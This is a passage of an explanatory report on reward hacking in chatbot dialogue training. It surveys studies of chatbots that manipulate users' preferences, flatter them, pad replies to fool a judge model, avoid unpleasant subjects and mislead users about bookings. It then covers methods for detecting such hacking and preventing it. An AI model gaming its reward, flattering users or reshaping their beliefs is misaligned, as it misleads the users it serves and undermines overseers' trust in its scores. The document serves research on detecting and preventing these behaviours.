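Even a company that wanted only to serve its users and could read their preferences perfectly would have to decide which of a user's preferences count when the chatbot can change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. In the end she eats fast food without guilt and is truly content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

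The formula for the return requires choosing which $\theta$ to attach to $R$. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices and find a weakness in each.

| Who or what judges | Reason for choosing it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment ($\theta_t$) | She is the one having the experience | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The user at the end ($\theta_H$) | Hindsight is better informed | Any change succeeds if she ends up endorsing it |
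| The user at the start ($\theta_0$) | The chatbot gains nothing by winning her over | Holds her to wishes she might have outgrown |
| The user as she would have been without the chatbot | Allows for natural growth | Gives up on helping her grow further |
| The user at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Removes the incentive directly | Often leaves the chatbot able to do almost nothing |
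| The user now, for the next reply only | The chatbot cannot exploit the future | One reply can still influence her, and the chatbot can no longer plan ahead |
| One chosen version, such as a better-informed self | Settles the disagreement | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, unanimously | No version of her is worse off than without the chatbot | Often permits only inaction |

Judging a chatbot by the user's initial wishes can still lead it to change the user, even though this seems like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, but the assistant must keep him writing because only his original wish counts.

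The unanimous answer is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy when the user in state $\theta$ judges all of it. They accept a policy only if

$$J_\theta(\pi) \ge J_\theta(\pi_{\text{none}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{none}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and then choose among the accepted policies one that no other improves on for every version of the user. In Bob's case, the sceptic rejects every dose of conspiracy theories, so only doing nothing passes.

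The same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, so the system's role in producing the converted Bob's opinion is not enough reason to discount it. If Bob hated exercise and came to love it after a coach's persistent encouragement, few would dismiss his later opinion. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone cannot separate legitimate influence from illegitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their examples show that each rule can fail, but not that it would fail often in practice.

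At least for a single reply, a heart or thumbs-up comes closest to a judgement by the user as they are after reading it. Asking users weeks later whether they regret a conversation gives them time to discover its consequences, but users whose beliefs the chatbot has changed may still be happy with the result.

### Ratings in real conversations

The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues offers some evidence on how users' ratings vary with what they did afterwards. It covered 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. One version of Claude screened out conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. More than 95 per cent of these severity ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. To protect users' privacy, the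 researchers read summaries of groups of conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude wrote. The ratings in the table come from the study's separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations and show whether the share of thumbs-up was above or below that set's average.

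| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Ratings where there was moderate or severe potential | Ratings where it had apparently happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Above average | Below average |

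The severe rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Milder potential of each type was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. It was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, so people like those Williams and colleagues simulated do use these products. The study did not test whether vulnerable users reward harmful advice more than others do.

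The ratings fit the idea that users approve of some conversations until they discover the consequences, and that those with false beliefs may never discover them. However, the pattern partly results from how the researchers identified the cases. The signs of distorted actions included expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and people who write that are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The signs of distorted beliefs included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had rated a conversation before and after acting on it.

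The study also cannot show that Claude changed anyone, because it covers single conversations. A user who arrived with an elaborate theory of persecution may have held it for years. In conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude mostly validated what users already thought and rarely made things up. Anthropic emphasises that users were active participants who asked for verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them. This limits the study as evidence of manipulation, but a reward based on approval would favour giving people such verdicts whether or not they had asked.

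The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. A shift towards the riskiest subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within those subjects. The kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

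Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether training would favour such replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not substantially raise or lower the share of replies that took over the user's judgement. A reward model trained on more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore avoid amplifying the problem. However, the automatic grader was noisy, and choosing the best of 32 replies is fairly mild optimisation. The test also scored one reply at a time, so it could not detect an incentive to change a user gradually over many conversations.

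## Detecting that a score has stopped tracking quality

A chatbot's score can rise because the chatbot is getting better or because it is exploiting its reward model. To tell which is happening, a developer needs a second source of information about quality whose errors differ from the score's.

The earlier example of 16 draft replies shows why. The winning draft scores about 2.5 on average, with half from quality and half from the first judge's random error. Suppose a second judge also scores each draft as its quality plus a random error with variance 1. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the second judge gives the winner 1.25 on average, and the developer can see that the first score was inflated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second judge gives the winner 2.25 on average, and nearly all of the gain looks real.

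### Scoring with a second judge

The most direct check is to score replies with a judge that was not used in training. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, show how far such a check can diverge from the training score. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. A copy of the same model served as the judge, comparing each prediction with the person's real reply and giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

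The researchers also measured the probability the trained model assigned to the real replies, and asked two annotators to choose between the model's reply and the real one without knowing which was which. For comparison, they trained other versions directly on the real replies.

| Training | Final judge score (out of 2) | Average log-probability of real replies | Model's reply beats the real one |
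|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| On the judge's score | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| On the judge's score, reasoning before each reply | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| On real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| On real replies, reasoning before each reply | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's score rose throughout training, while the real replies became less probable and annotators never preferred the model's version. The model had learned to write at great length, repeat details from the conversation, ask needless questions and offer several alternative lines in brackets. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, which led to new ones. They report that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge not used in training, but give no figures.

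The two judges' scores had agreed fairly well beforehand, with a correlation above 0.5 on 100 samples. As with any reward model, agreement on ordinary replies did not guarantee agreement on the replies that training produced.

A stronger judge can also be weak on the qualities that matter most in conversation. In a test on 50 samples, Claude's scores correlated with human ratings at more than 0.5 for meaning and information, but only about 0.35 for intention and style. Rewards for sentiment or engagement are likely to change a chatbot's style, so a developer who relied on this judge could miss much of the damage.

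Checking a chatbot against real human replies requires no judge, but it measures how closely the chatbot resembles people. This suited Gandhi and colleagues, who wanted a model to imitate people. A chatbot that comforted users better than most people do would also assign low probability to the real replies.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues train chatbot characters using a reward model that scores each reply separately, then evaluate them with that model and a second one that compares two replies and picks the better one. Both models started from the same Llama model and learned from annotators' preferences, so many of their errors probably overlap.

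Before the public launch, human annotators provided a more independent check. They chatted with a character and, at each turn, chose between replies from the new and previous versions. The conversation then continued with one of the two replies, picked at random, so that neither version controlled its direction. Annotators preferred the new version in 50.2 to 52.5 per cent of comparisons, while the reward model scored it higher in 53.6 to 57.6 per cent. The reward model correctly predicted the direction of each change but overestimated its size.

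Human judgements are noisy, however, and the noise can hide real differences. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues compared trained reward models with an untrained one. When tested against single annotators' choices, the untrained model was 59.0 per cent accurate and the trained ones were 58.9 to 60.2 per cent accurate. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the untrained model reached 66.8 per cent and the trained ones about 71 per cent. A developer who collects one opinion per reply could similarly fail to notice that a chatbot has become worse. Testing only on unanimous cases, though, leaves out the subtle ones.

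### Counting phrases, emojis and length

Counting surface features takes less work than judging quality. The developer chooses a feature, such as emojis or a particular phrase, and compares how often it appears before and after training.

Nie and colleagues also look for such features in the training data. They compare how common each one is in the replies that annotators preferred and rejected, and in those that rejection sampling kept and discarded. A phrase that is much more common in the preferred or kept replies may spread during training, as "bye" did in Meta's assistant. They then track the feature after each stage of training to find which stage made it more common. In one such count, 4.1 per cent of replies contained "OMG" and 3.2 per cent contained "mind blown".

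Counting how often a phrase appears does not distinguish good uses from bad ones. The assistant should say goodbye when the user does, so a better measure is how often it says "bye" to users who have not said goodbye. Removing a symptom can leave its cause in place. In the simulated booking experiment described earlier, filtering out false confirmations led the chatbot to talk users out of booking instead.

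The main weakness is that someone has to think of the feature first. Han and colleagues used a sentiment classifier and read sample conversations to see how training on hearts had changed Meta's assistant. They warn that this approach does not scale and can miss subtler changes. They also find user feedback especially hard to interpret, because users, not researchers, decide what it rewards.

### How many replies a test needs

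The cost of a test depends on how common the symptom is and how much it changes. Suppose a symptom appears in a share $p_1$ of the old version's replies and $p_2$ of the new version's. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none, a developer needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent replies from each version. The table applies this formula to the "bye" and heart figures from Meta's assistant. It also includes the helpfulness gaps estimated earlier, where annotators would prefer the version without a heart reward 52 or 56 per cent of the time. Those two rows use the corresponding formula for a comparison with an even split.

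| Change | From | To | Approximate sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More replies contain "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 1,300 replies per version |
| Annotators clearly prefer the old version | 50% | 56% | 540 comparisons |
| Annotators slightly prefer the old version | 50% | 52% | 4,900 comparisons |
| Hearts rise by 28 per cent | 0.1% | 0.128% | 230,000 replies per version |
| Hearts rise by 9.7 per cent | 0.1% | 0.1097% | 1.7 million replies per version |

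Detecting the smaller rise in hearts takes more than a thousand times as many replies as detecting the rise in "bye". With a million prompts per group, the minimum in Meta's test, a developer would detect a true 9.7 per cent rise in hearts only a little more than half the time. Measuring hearts also requires live users, while a developer can count "bye" before release by running both versions on stored messages.

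Replies from the same conversation are not independent, so a developer who samples several from each conversation needs more replies in total. With 20 replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 in the use of "bye" within a conversation, the number of replies needed nearly triples, from about 1,300 to 3,700. Taking one reply from each conversation avoids the problem.

Monitoring a known symptom therefore takes little data, and so does finding an unforeseen phrase. A developer could check 10,000 phrases at once and divide the permitted false-alarm rate by 10,000 to allow for the number of tests. Detecting the same rise in "bye" would then take about 4,800 replies per version. A change that has no fixed wording is much harder to detect. A chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel may use different words each time. Phrase counts would then miss the pattern, and someone would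 have to think of checking whose side the chatbot takes.

### Measuring range and testing for avoidance

Measures of word variety can detect when a chatbot's replies become less varied, without a list of suspicious phrases. The simplest measure divides the number of different pairs of adjacent words in a set of replies by the total number of pairs. Longer texts repeat more pairs, so the samples being compared should contain the same number of words.

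This measure would miss much of the narrowing in the wedding stories, which can use fresh wording for the same event. Embeddings help here. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. If $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the embeddings of $n$ replies, their spread is

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),$$

where the cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. Many stories about weddings would have a low spread even if no two shared a sentence. The developer should measure both the spread of repeated replies to one message and the spread across different messages, because a chatbot may give one user varied replies that all resemble those it gives to everyone else.

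Range is not the same as quality, since random nonsense is extremely varied. It also says little about avoidance. In the earlier illustration with the dead dog, variety rose slightly as the chatbot became less willing to discuss the loss. A separate test for avoidance could work as follows:

1. Write a fixed set of messages about subjects such as bereavement, debt, illness and injustice. Pair each with a pleasant message of similar length and form, such as "my dog died" and "my dog had puppies".
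2. Generate replies to every message from the chatbot before and after training, with the same sampling settings.
3. Ask raters who do not know which version wrote each reply whether it engages with the subject, acknowledges it and moves on, or ignores it. They should rate its tone separately.
4. Calculate the share of replies that engage with the subject, for each version and each type of message.

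If $U$ is that share, the measure of avoidance is

$$A = \big(U^{\text{before}}_{\text{unpleasant}}-U^{\text{after}}_{\text{unpleasant}}\big)-\big(U^{\text{before}}_{\text{pleasant}}-U^{\text{after}}_{\text{pleasant}}\big).$$

The second bracket removes any general tendency to wander off the subject. Suppose training reduces engagement with unpleasant subjects from 60 to 48 per cent, as in the milder case in the illustration, while engagement with pleasant ones stays at 90 per cent. $A$ is then 12 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 365 replies on each type of subject from each version. A small team could rate these in a few days.

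A chatbot may also console a user about a dead dog in its first reply and change the subject in its third. The test should include some longer conversations in which a scripted user returns to the subject and raters record when the chatbot first leaves it. It should also include users who ask to talk about something else, to check that the chatbot changes the subject when asked.

Such a test covers only the subjects and phrasings on its list. Standard sycophancy tests had the same weakness in the experiment with simulated users. Developers would need to add new messages from recent conversations and keep the whole set out of training.

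### Signals inside the models

Some researchers look for reward hacking in the numbers that a model computes internally. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each conversation and reply into a short list of numbers, $S$. If $X$ is the text and $Y$ is the annotator's preference, training maximises

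$$I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards $S$ for predicting the preference. The second penalises it for keeping other details of the text.

The detection method compares the trained chatbot's replies with those of the model it started from. The researchers calculate the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the starting model's lists, then measure how far each new reply lies from them:

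$$d^2=(S-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(S-\mu).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the numbers normally vary together. Suppose the list contains only warmth and length, which have a correlation of 0.9 in the starting model's replies. A reply two standard deviations above average in both has a squared distance of 4.2, and about 12 per cent of ordinary replies are at least that far out. A reply that is equally warm but two standard deviations shorter than average has a squared distance of 80, which would almost never occur by chance.

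If the starting model's lists are normally distributed, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives each reply a p-value. The outlier index is the share of replies with a p-value below 0.01. It should be about 1 per cent if nothing has changed. The real baseline is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers discard the starting model's most extreme replies before the calculation.

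When four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained against an ordinary reward model, the index stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Replies that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were mostly outliers. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to look for familiar problems, such as excessive caution, missing the point and repetition, so the results do not show that the index would catch a new kind of hacking. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably indicate hacking, so a company would have to train an InfoRM model to use this method, even if only as a monitor.

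The index measures how unusual a reply is compared with the starting model's replies, so it is particularly weak at detecting sycophancy. If the starting model flatters users in 30 per cent of its replies and training raises the share to 80 per cent, each flattering reply may still look ordinary. A real improvement could also look like an outlier.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), proposes a measure taken from the chatbot itself. A language model processes text in layers, each of which receives a list of numbers and produces another. The energy loss of a layer is

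$$\Delta E=\lVert h^{\text{in}}\rVert_1-\lVert h^{\text{out}}\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute values going in minus the sum coming out, averaged over the tokens of a reply. In the final layer, this loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning, and it rose most for replies that GPT-4 labelled as hacking. Those labels agreed with human judgements more than 95 per cent of the time. Because some increase is normal, a developer would still need to decide how much is too much.

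The paper offers a theorem to explain why high energy loss should accompany replies that ignore the conversation. The theorem sets an upper limit on how much a reply can depend on the conversation, and the limit varies with $\mathbb{E}[(\Delta E+\alpha)^2]$. But the paper defines $\alpha$ as the average size of the output minus that of the input, which is the negative of the average energy loss. The expression is therefore the variance of the energy loss, and a uniform rise in energy loss would leave it unchanged. A second theorem relates the limit to the size of the final layer's output. It fits the findings better, since the energy loss grew mainly because that output shrank.

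The researchers also directly measured how much a reply depends on the conversation, by comparing how predictable it is with and without the preceding messages. This comparison could be a useful test on its own. "Bye! Take care" is almost as predictable without the conversation as with it, while a question about the user's dog is less predictable without it.

Other monitors learn to recognise hacking from examples. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) recorded the internal activity of two versions of a model, one of them trained on examples of reward hacking. It reduced the recordings to a smaller set of features and trained a classifier on them to estimate the probability that a reply is a hack while the model is still writing it. *hacktrace* (2026), which studies monitors for computer code, notes that labels in such work can identify which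 version wrote a text rather than whether the text is a hack. Its own labels come from hidden tests of the code and from a judge. Conversation has no equivalent of a hidden test, so the labels for a chatbot monitor would have to come from people or another judge, and the monitor would learn their mistakes.

### Delayed outcomes and long-running control groups

Following up with users is slower, but it can reveal harm that reading the replies would not. A company could randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot and ask them a month after a conversation whether they regretted it, followed the advice, or felt more or less lonely. It would then compare the answers between versions.

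Small effects require large samples. If 10 per cent of users regret their conversations with the old version and 11 per cent regret those with the new one, the company needs about 15,000 answers from each group to detect the difference. If only one user in 20 answers, it has to ask nearly 300,000 in each group. The people who answer may also differ from those who do not, especially if the new version has driven some users away.

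A long-running control group addresses another weakness of ordinary A/B tests, their short duration. Multiplying the eight changes in depth from Nie and colleagues' one-week tests gives a total rise of about 74 per cent. But some of each gain may have come from novelty that wore off after the test, and a slow loss of trust would not appear within a week. Meta's chart of cumulative growth cannot show how much of the gain lasted, because, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, other factors contributed to the growth.

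Meta could have measured the combined effect of its updates by keeping a small random group of users on version 7 throughout and comparing them with everyone else at the end. The comparison would be less clean because the group would still need urgent safety fixes, and it would not show which update was responsible for the effect. To detect harm to users, the company would also have to measure outcomes other than engagement.

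### Expert testers and users' own reports

People who talk to a chatbot freely can notice problems that nobody has defined in advance. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, but the company gave more weight to the favourable A/B test. Testers' impressions are hard to weigh against a number, but if testers saved the exchanges that bothered them, the developer could turn those exchanges into a test and run it on both the old and new versions.

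Users have also developed their own ways to detect sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Some users recognised sycophancy from stock praise, such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of a reply. Others tested the chatbot with something they already knew. One presented deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Users also pretended to be someone else, compared answers from different chatbots, and noticed when an answer changed with the wording of the question.

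Developers could automate several of these checks. They could submit the same flawed plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, or describe a quarrel from each side in separate conversations. A chatbot that praises the plan only when it belongs to the user, or tells both sides they are right, is responding to the person rather than the facts. Unlike a phrase count, these tests don't depend on the chatbot using particular words.

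Users' reports are less reliable as a record of when a chatbot changed. One user in the study recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April 2025 and became too agreeable after May, but OpenAI withdrew an update for sycophancy in April. The study also cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers found posts by searching for words related to sycophancy and used word lists to estimate how often each complaint appeared.

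Noshin and colleagues also found users who sought affirmation, often because they were isolated or coping with trauma or mental illness, and who said it helped. Some of them may be right, but others may be among the people the chatbot harms most, and a company that waited for complaints would not hear from them.

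## Preventing reward hacking in dialogue training

Developers can intervene at every stage of training, from choosing which conversations to train on to deciding how to use users' reactions. But researchers have tested few of these remedies on real users. Most evidence comes from experiments that use a larger reward model in place of human judgement, or from coding tasks where a program can check the answer.

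| What developers change | Remedy | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| How far training goes | KL penalty | Paid participants chatting with small chatbots |
| How far training goes | Chi-squared penalty | Scores from a larger reward model |
| The reward model | Ensembles | Scores from other models |
| The reward model | Separating length from quality | Single replies to instructions |
| How rewards combine | Constraints | Automatic scores on everyday dialogue |
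| When raters judge | Simulated consequences | Simulated customers, then a study with people |
| What the model learns from the reward | Inoculation prompting | Coding, arithmetic and advice questions |
| Where users' reactions go | Lower weight, or data selection only | Live users of Meta's apps |

### Limiting how far training goes

The simplest way to limit reward hacking is to stop training early. A developer saves copies of the chatbot during training, asks independent judges to compare them, and releases the one they like best. The choice is no more reliable than the judges, and it requires many comparisons because copies saved near the peak in quality differ little.

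A KL penalty doesn't need a second judge, but Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. In experiments by Jaques and colleagues, the penalty kept a small chatbot's English plausible, but people still rated the original language model higher.

A strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports experiments on problems with checkable answers, where training sometimes reduced reward hacking without any penalty. In one such case, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty keeps a model close to its original mix of honest and dishonest solutions, which helps only if further training would increase the dishonest share. A chatbot that already flatters its users would similarly retain much of its flattery under a strong penalty.

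*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a different penalty. It builds on the paper's definition, mentioned earlier, in which reward hacking leaves a policy with less true reward than it started with. Training that raised the number of hearts but left quality unchanged would not count as reward hacking. The penalty's strength depends on $r$, the positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the starting policy's replies.

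To see where their penalty comes from, rescale the proxy $P$ and the true reward $T$ so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and an error $E$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E.$$

Training can raise the average of $P$ through $T$, through $E$, or both. A change of policy cannot raise the average error by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

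$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

is the chi-squared divergence between the trained and starting policies. If $\Delta$ stands for the change in an average, it follows that

$$\Delta T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the proxy has risen by more than the square-root term, the true reward must have risen too. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the chatbot to maximise the proxy minus that term.

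The guarantee is conservative. In the earlier example, where quality and error varied equally, $r$ is 0.71. For the best of four drafts, the formula guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.32, while the actual average gain is 0.73. For the best of 16 drafts, it guarantees no gain, although the actual average gain is 1.25.

Chi-squared divergence is much better than KL divergence at detecting rare, greatly overrated replies. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, KL divergence was only about 0.15, while chi-squared divergence was about 100,000.

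In practice the difference was small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median and standard deviation of five training runs at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training | True reward, as scored by the larger model |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
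| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. The chi-squared version gained about 30 per cent more than the KL version, but the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the spread among the KL runs. The larger reward model was also an imperfect measure of quality, since the researchers found that a policy trained directly on it could hack it.

To choose the penalty's strength from the formula, a developer would also have to know $r$, which requires a measure of true quality. Ratings of a sample of ordinary replies could provide an estimate, but it will be too high if the ratings come from the same users who give the hearts.

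The same theory suggests penalising changes in whole conversations, not just in single replies. If a chatbot's chance of leaving a sad subject for good rises from 10 to 20 per cent per reply, the KL divergence for each reply is only 0.04, but the chance that the conversation is still on the subject after ten replies falls from 35 to 11 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues measured this kind of drift in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Penalties on individual actions did not improve patients' results over the starting policy. A chi-squared penalty on changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurred achieved about 86 per cent of the gain from training on the true reward. The two approaches are equivalent when a developer trains one reply at a time, so the researchers could not compare them on their language model.

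*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which steers training towards settings where small changes in the model's parameters barely affect the reward. The paper compares this with a KL penalty and with periodically resetting the policy from which the KL penalty measures divergence. Gradient regularisation did best overall, with a clear lead when the reward model was weak, but resets did slightly better with the strongest reward model. The models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and none of the comparisons involved a chatbot's users.

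Best-of-n sampling needs its own limit because it does not change the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that penalizes drafts that differ from the chatbot's other drafts. A strange reply then needs a much higher score to be chosen, but the same penalty also applies to unusually good replies.

### Making the reward model harder to fool

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. The simplest way to combine their scores is to average them. More cautious methods use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement between the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested these methods in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a larger model as the judge. In best-of-n sampling, the cautious methods improved results by up to 70 per cent and nearly eliminated over-optimisation.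 In reinforcement learning, they reduced over-optimisation, and a small KL penalty prevented the rest.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows how these methods are related. If $p$ describes the uncertainty about a reply's reward $r$, the cautious version of its formula replaces the reward with

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For an ensemble, this approaches the average score when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the uncertainty is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Suppose an ensemble gives a cheerful reply an average score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a sympathetic reply an average of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the adjusted scores are 0.475 and 0.575, so the sympathetic reply ranks higher.

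Caution about unfamiliar replies can make a chatbot more likely to avoid subjects that users seldom mention. If bereavement rarely comes up, for example, the reward models will be trained on few examples of it, and their scores for the same reply may differ. The adjustment for this disagreement could then favour a familiar pleasantry over a thoughtful reply.

Ensembles help only to the extent that their members make different mistakes. If $k$ reward models have errors with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance $\rho + (1-\rho)/k$. In the earlier example of 16 drafts, a single reward model raised quality by 1.25. Five models with independent errors would raise it by 1.61. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, five models would raise it by only 1.30, and adding more would hardly help.

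Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of reward model ensembles. In one, the members had separate pretraining (the first stage, in which a language model learns from general text). In the other, they shared pretraining and differed only in later fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better. But some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made the same mistake.

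Pretraining each reward model separately takes a lot of compute, so developers often look for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one design in which several small output layers share one model, and another in which each member has its own small set of added trainable parameters. It cites an earlier comparison that found the second design more effective against reward hacking. Neither design would remove a bias in the labels. If five reward models learn from hearts, all five may overrate "bye", in which case taking the lowest of their scores will not help.

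Developers who know which feature causes trouble can try to remove it from the reward. *ODIN* (2024), by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, does this for length. The reward model has two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, and their sum has to predict annotators' choices. An additional loss,

$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length}),$$

pushes the correlation with length into $r_L$ and out of $r_Q$. Developers then discard $r_L$ and train the chatbot on $r_Q$ alone. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and produced better chatbots in tests on single instructions.

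A similar method could separate cheerfulness from quality, but it would also remove any part of quality that goes with cheerfulness, and a warm tone is often appropriate. The method also covers only features that someone has named, and a feature can persist in the chatbot's replies after it is removed from the score. At Meta, emoji use still rose after Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model.

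Reward shaping keeps the reward model but changes how its score becomes a reward. One method subtracts the score of an ordinary reference reply from the score of the chatbot's reply, then passes the difference through the function $\sigma$, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1. A difference of 2 points gives a reward of 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so training does little to push the chatbot toward extreme scores. This does not help with best-of-n, because the order of the drafts is unchanged.

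The survey also describes an approach that uses only comparisons among replies to the same message, so errors in the overall scale of the scores don't matter. But rankings can exaggerate trivial differences. If all the drafts of a story score between 0.97 and 0.99, the draft with the wedding still ranks first, even though its score is barely higher than the others.

### Setting floors instead of adding scores

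Developers often add several rewards together, as Han and colleagues did with helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. A high score on one can then make up for a low score on another. Suppose a user asks how to dispute a bank charge, and a company adds equal weights of helpfulness and cheerfulness. These scores are invented:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Cheerfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains every step plainly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
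| Explains the main steps warmly | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Says she has got this and wishes her luck | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The third reply wins although it barely helps. If the company instead requires helpfulness of at least 0.5 and then maximises cheerfulness, the warm explanation wins. Reducing the weight on cheerfulness to between 0.57 and 0.75 would produce the same choice, but another message would need a different weight.

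In reinforcement learning, developers usually apply such a constraint to an average. If $J_{\text{cheer}}$ and $J_{\text{help}}$ are the chatbot's average scores and $c$ is the floor, training maximises

$$J_{\text{cheer}} + \lambda\,(J_{\text{help}} - c)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. When helpfulness falls below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and helpfulness counts for more. When it is above the floor, $\lambda$ falls. *IR³* (2026) proposes the same mechanism with a ceiling. It estimates which part of a reward comes from exploitable features and raises $\lambda$ whenever the chatbot's average score on that part exceeds a limit.

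A floor on average helpfulness does not exclude the third reply, the empty encouragement. The company could reach an average of 0.5 by giving the warm explanation two-thirds of the time and the empty encouragement one-third of the time. Average cheerfulness would then be 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a chatbot that always explains. To exclude the empty encouragement, the company has to apply the floor to each reply, for instance by rejecting unhelpful drafts before comparing the rest.

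Both kinds of floor tend to pull quality down towards the minimum, because helpfulness above it adds no reward. A sensible floor would therefore be at least as high as the current chatbot's score. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, and the experiments with simulated users showed that a chatbot can learn from harmful replies that narrowly pass a filter.

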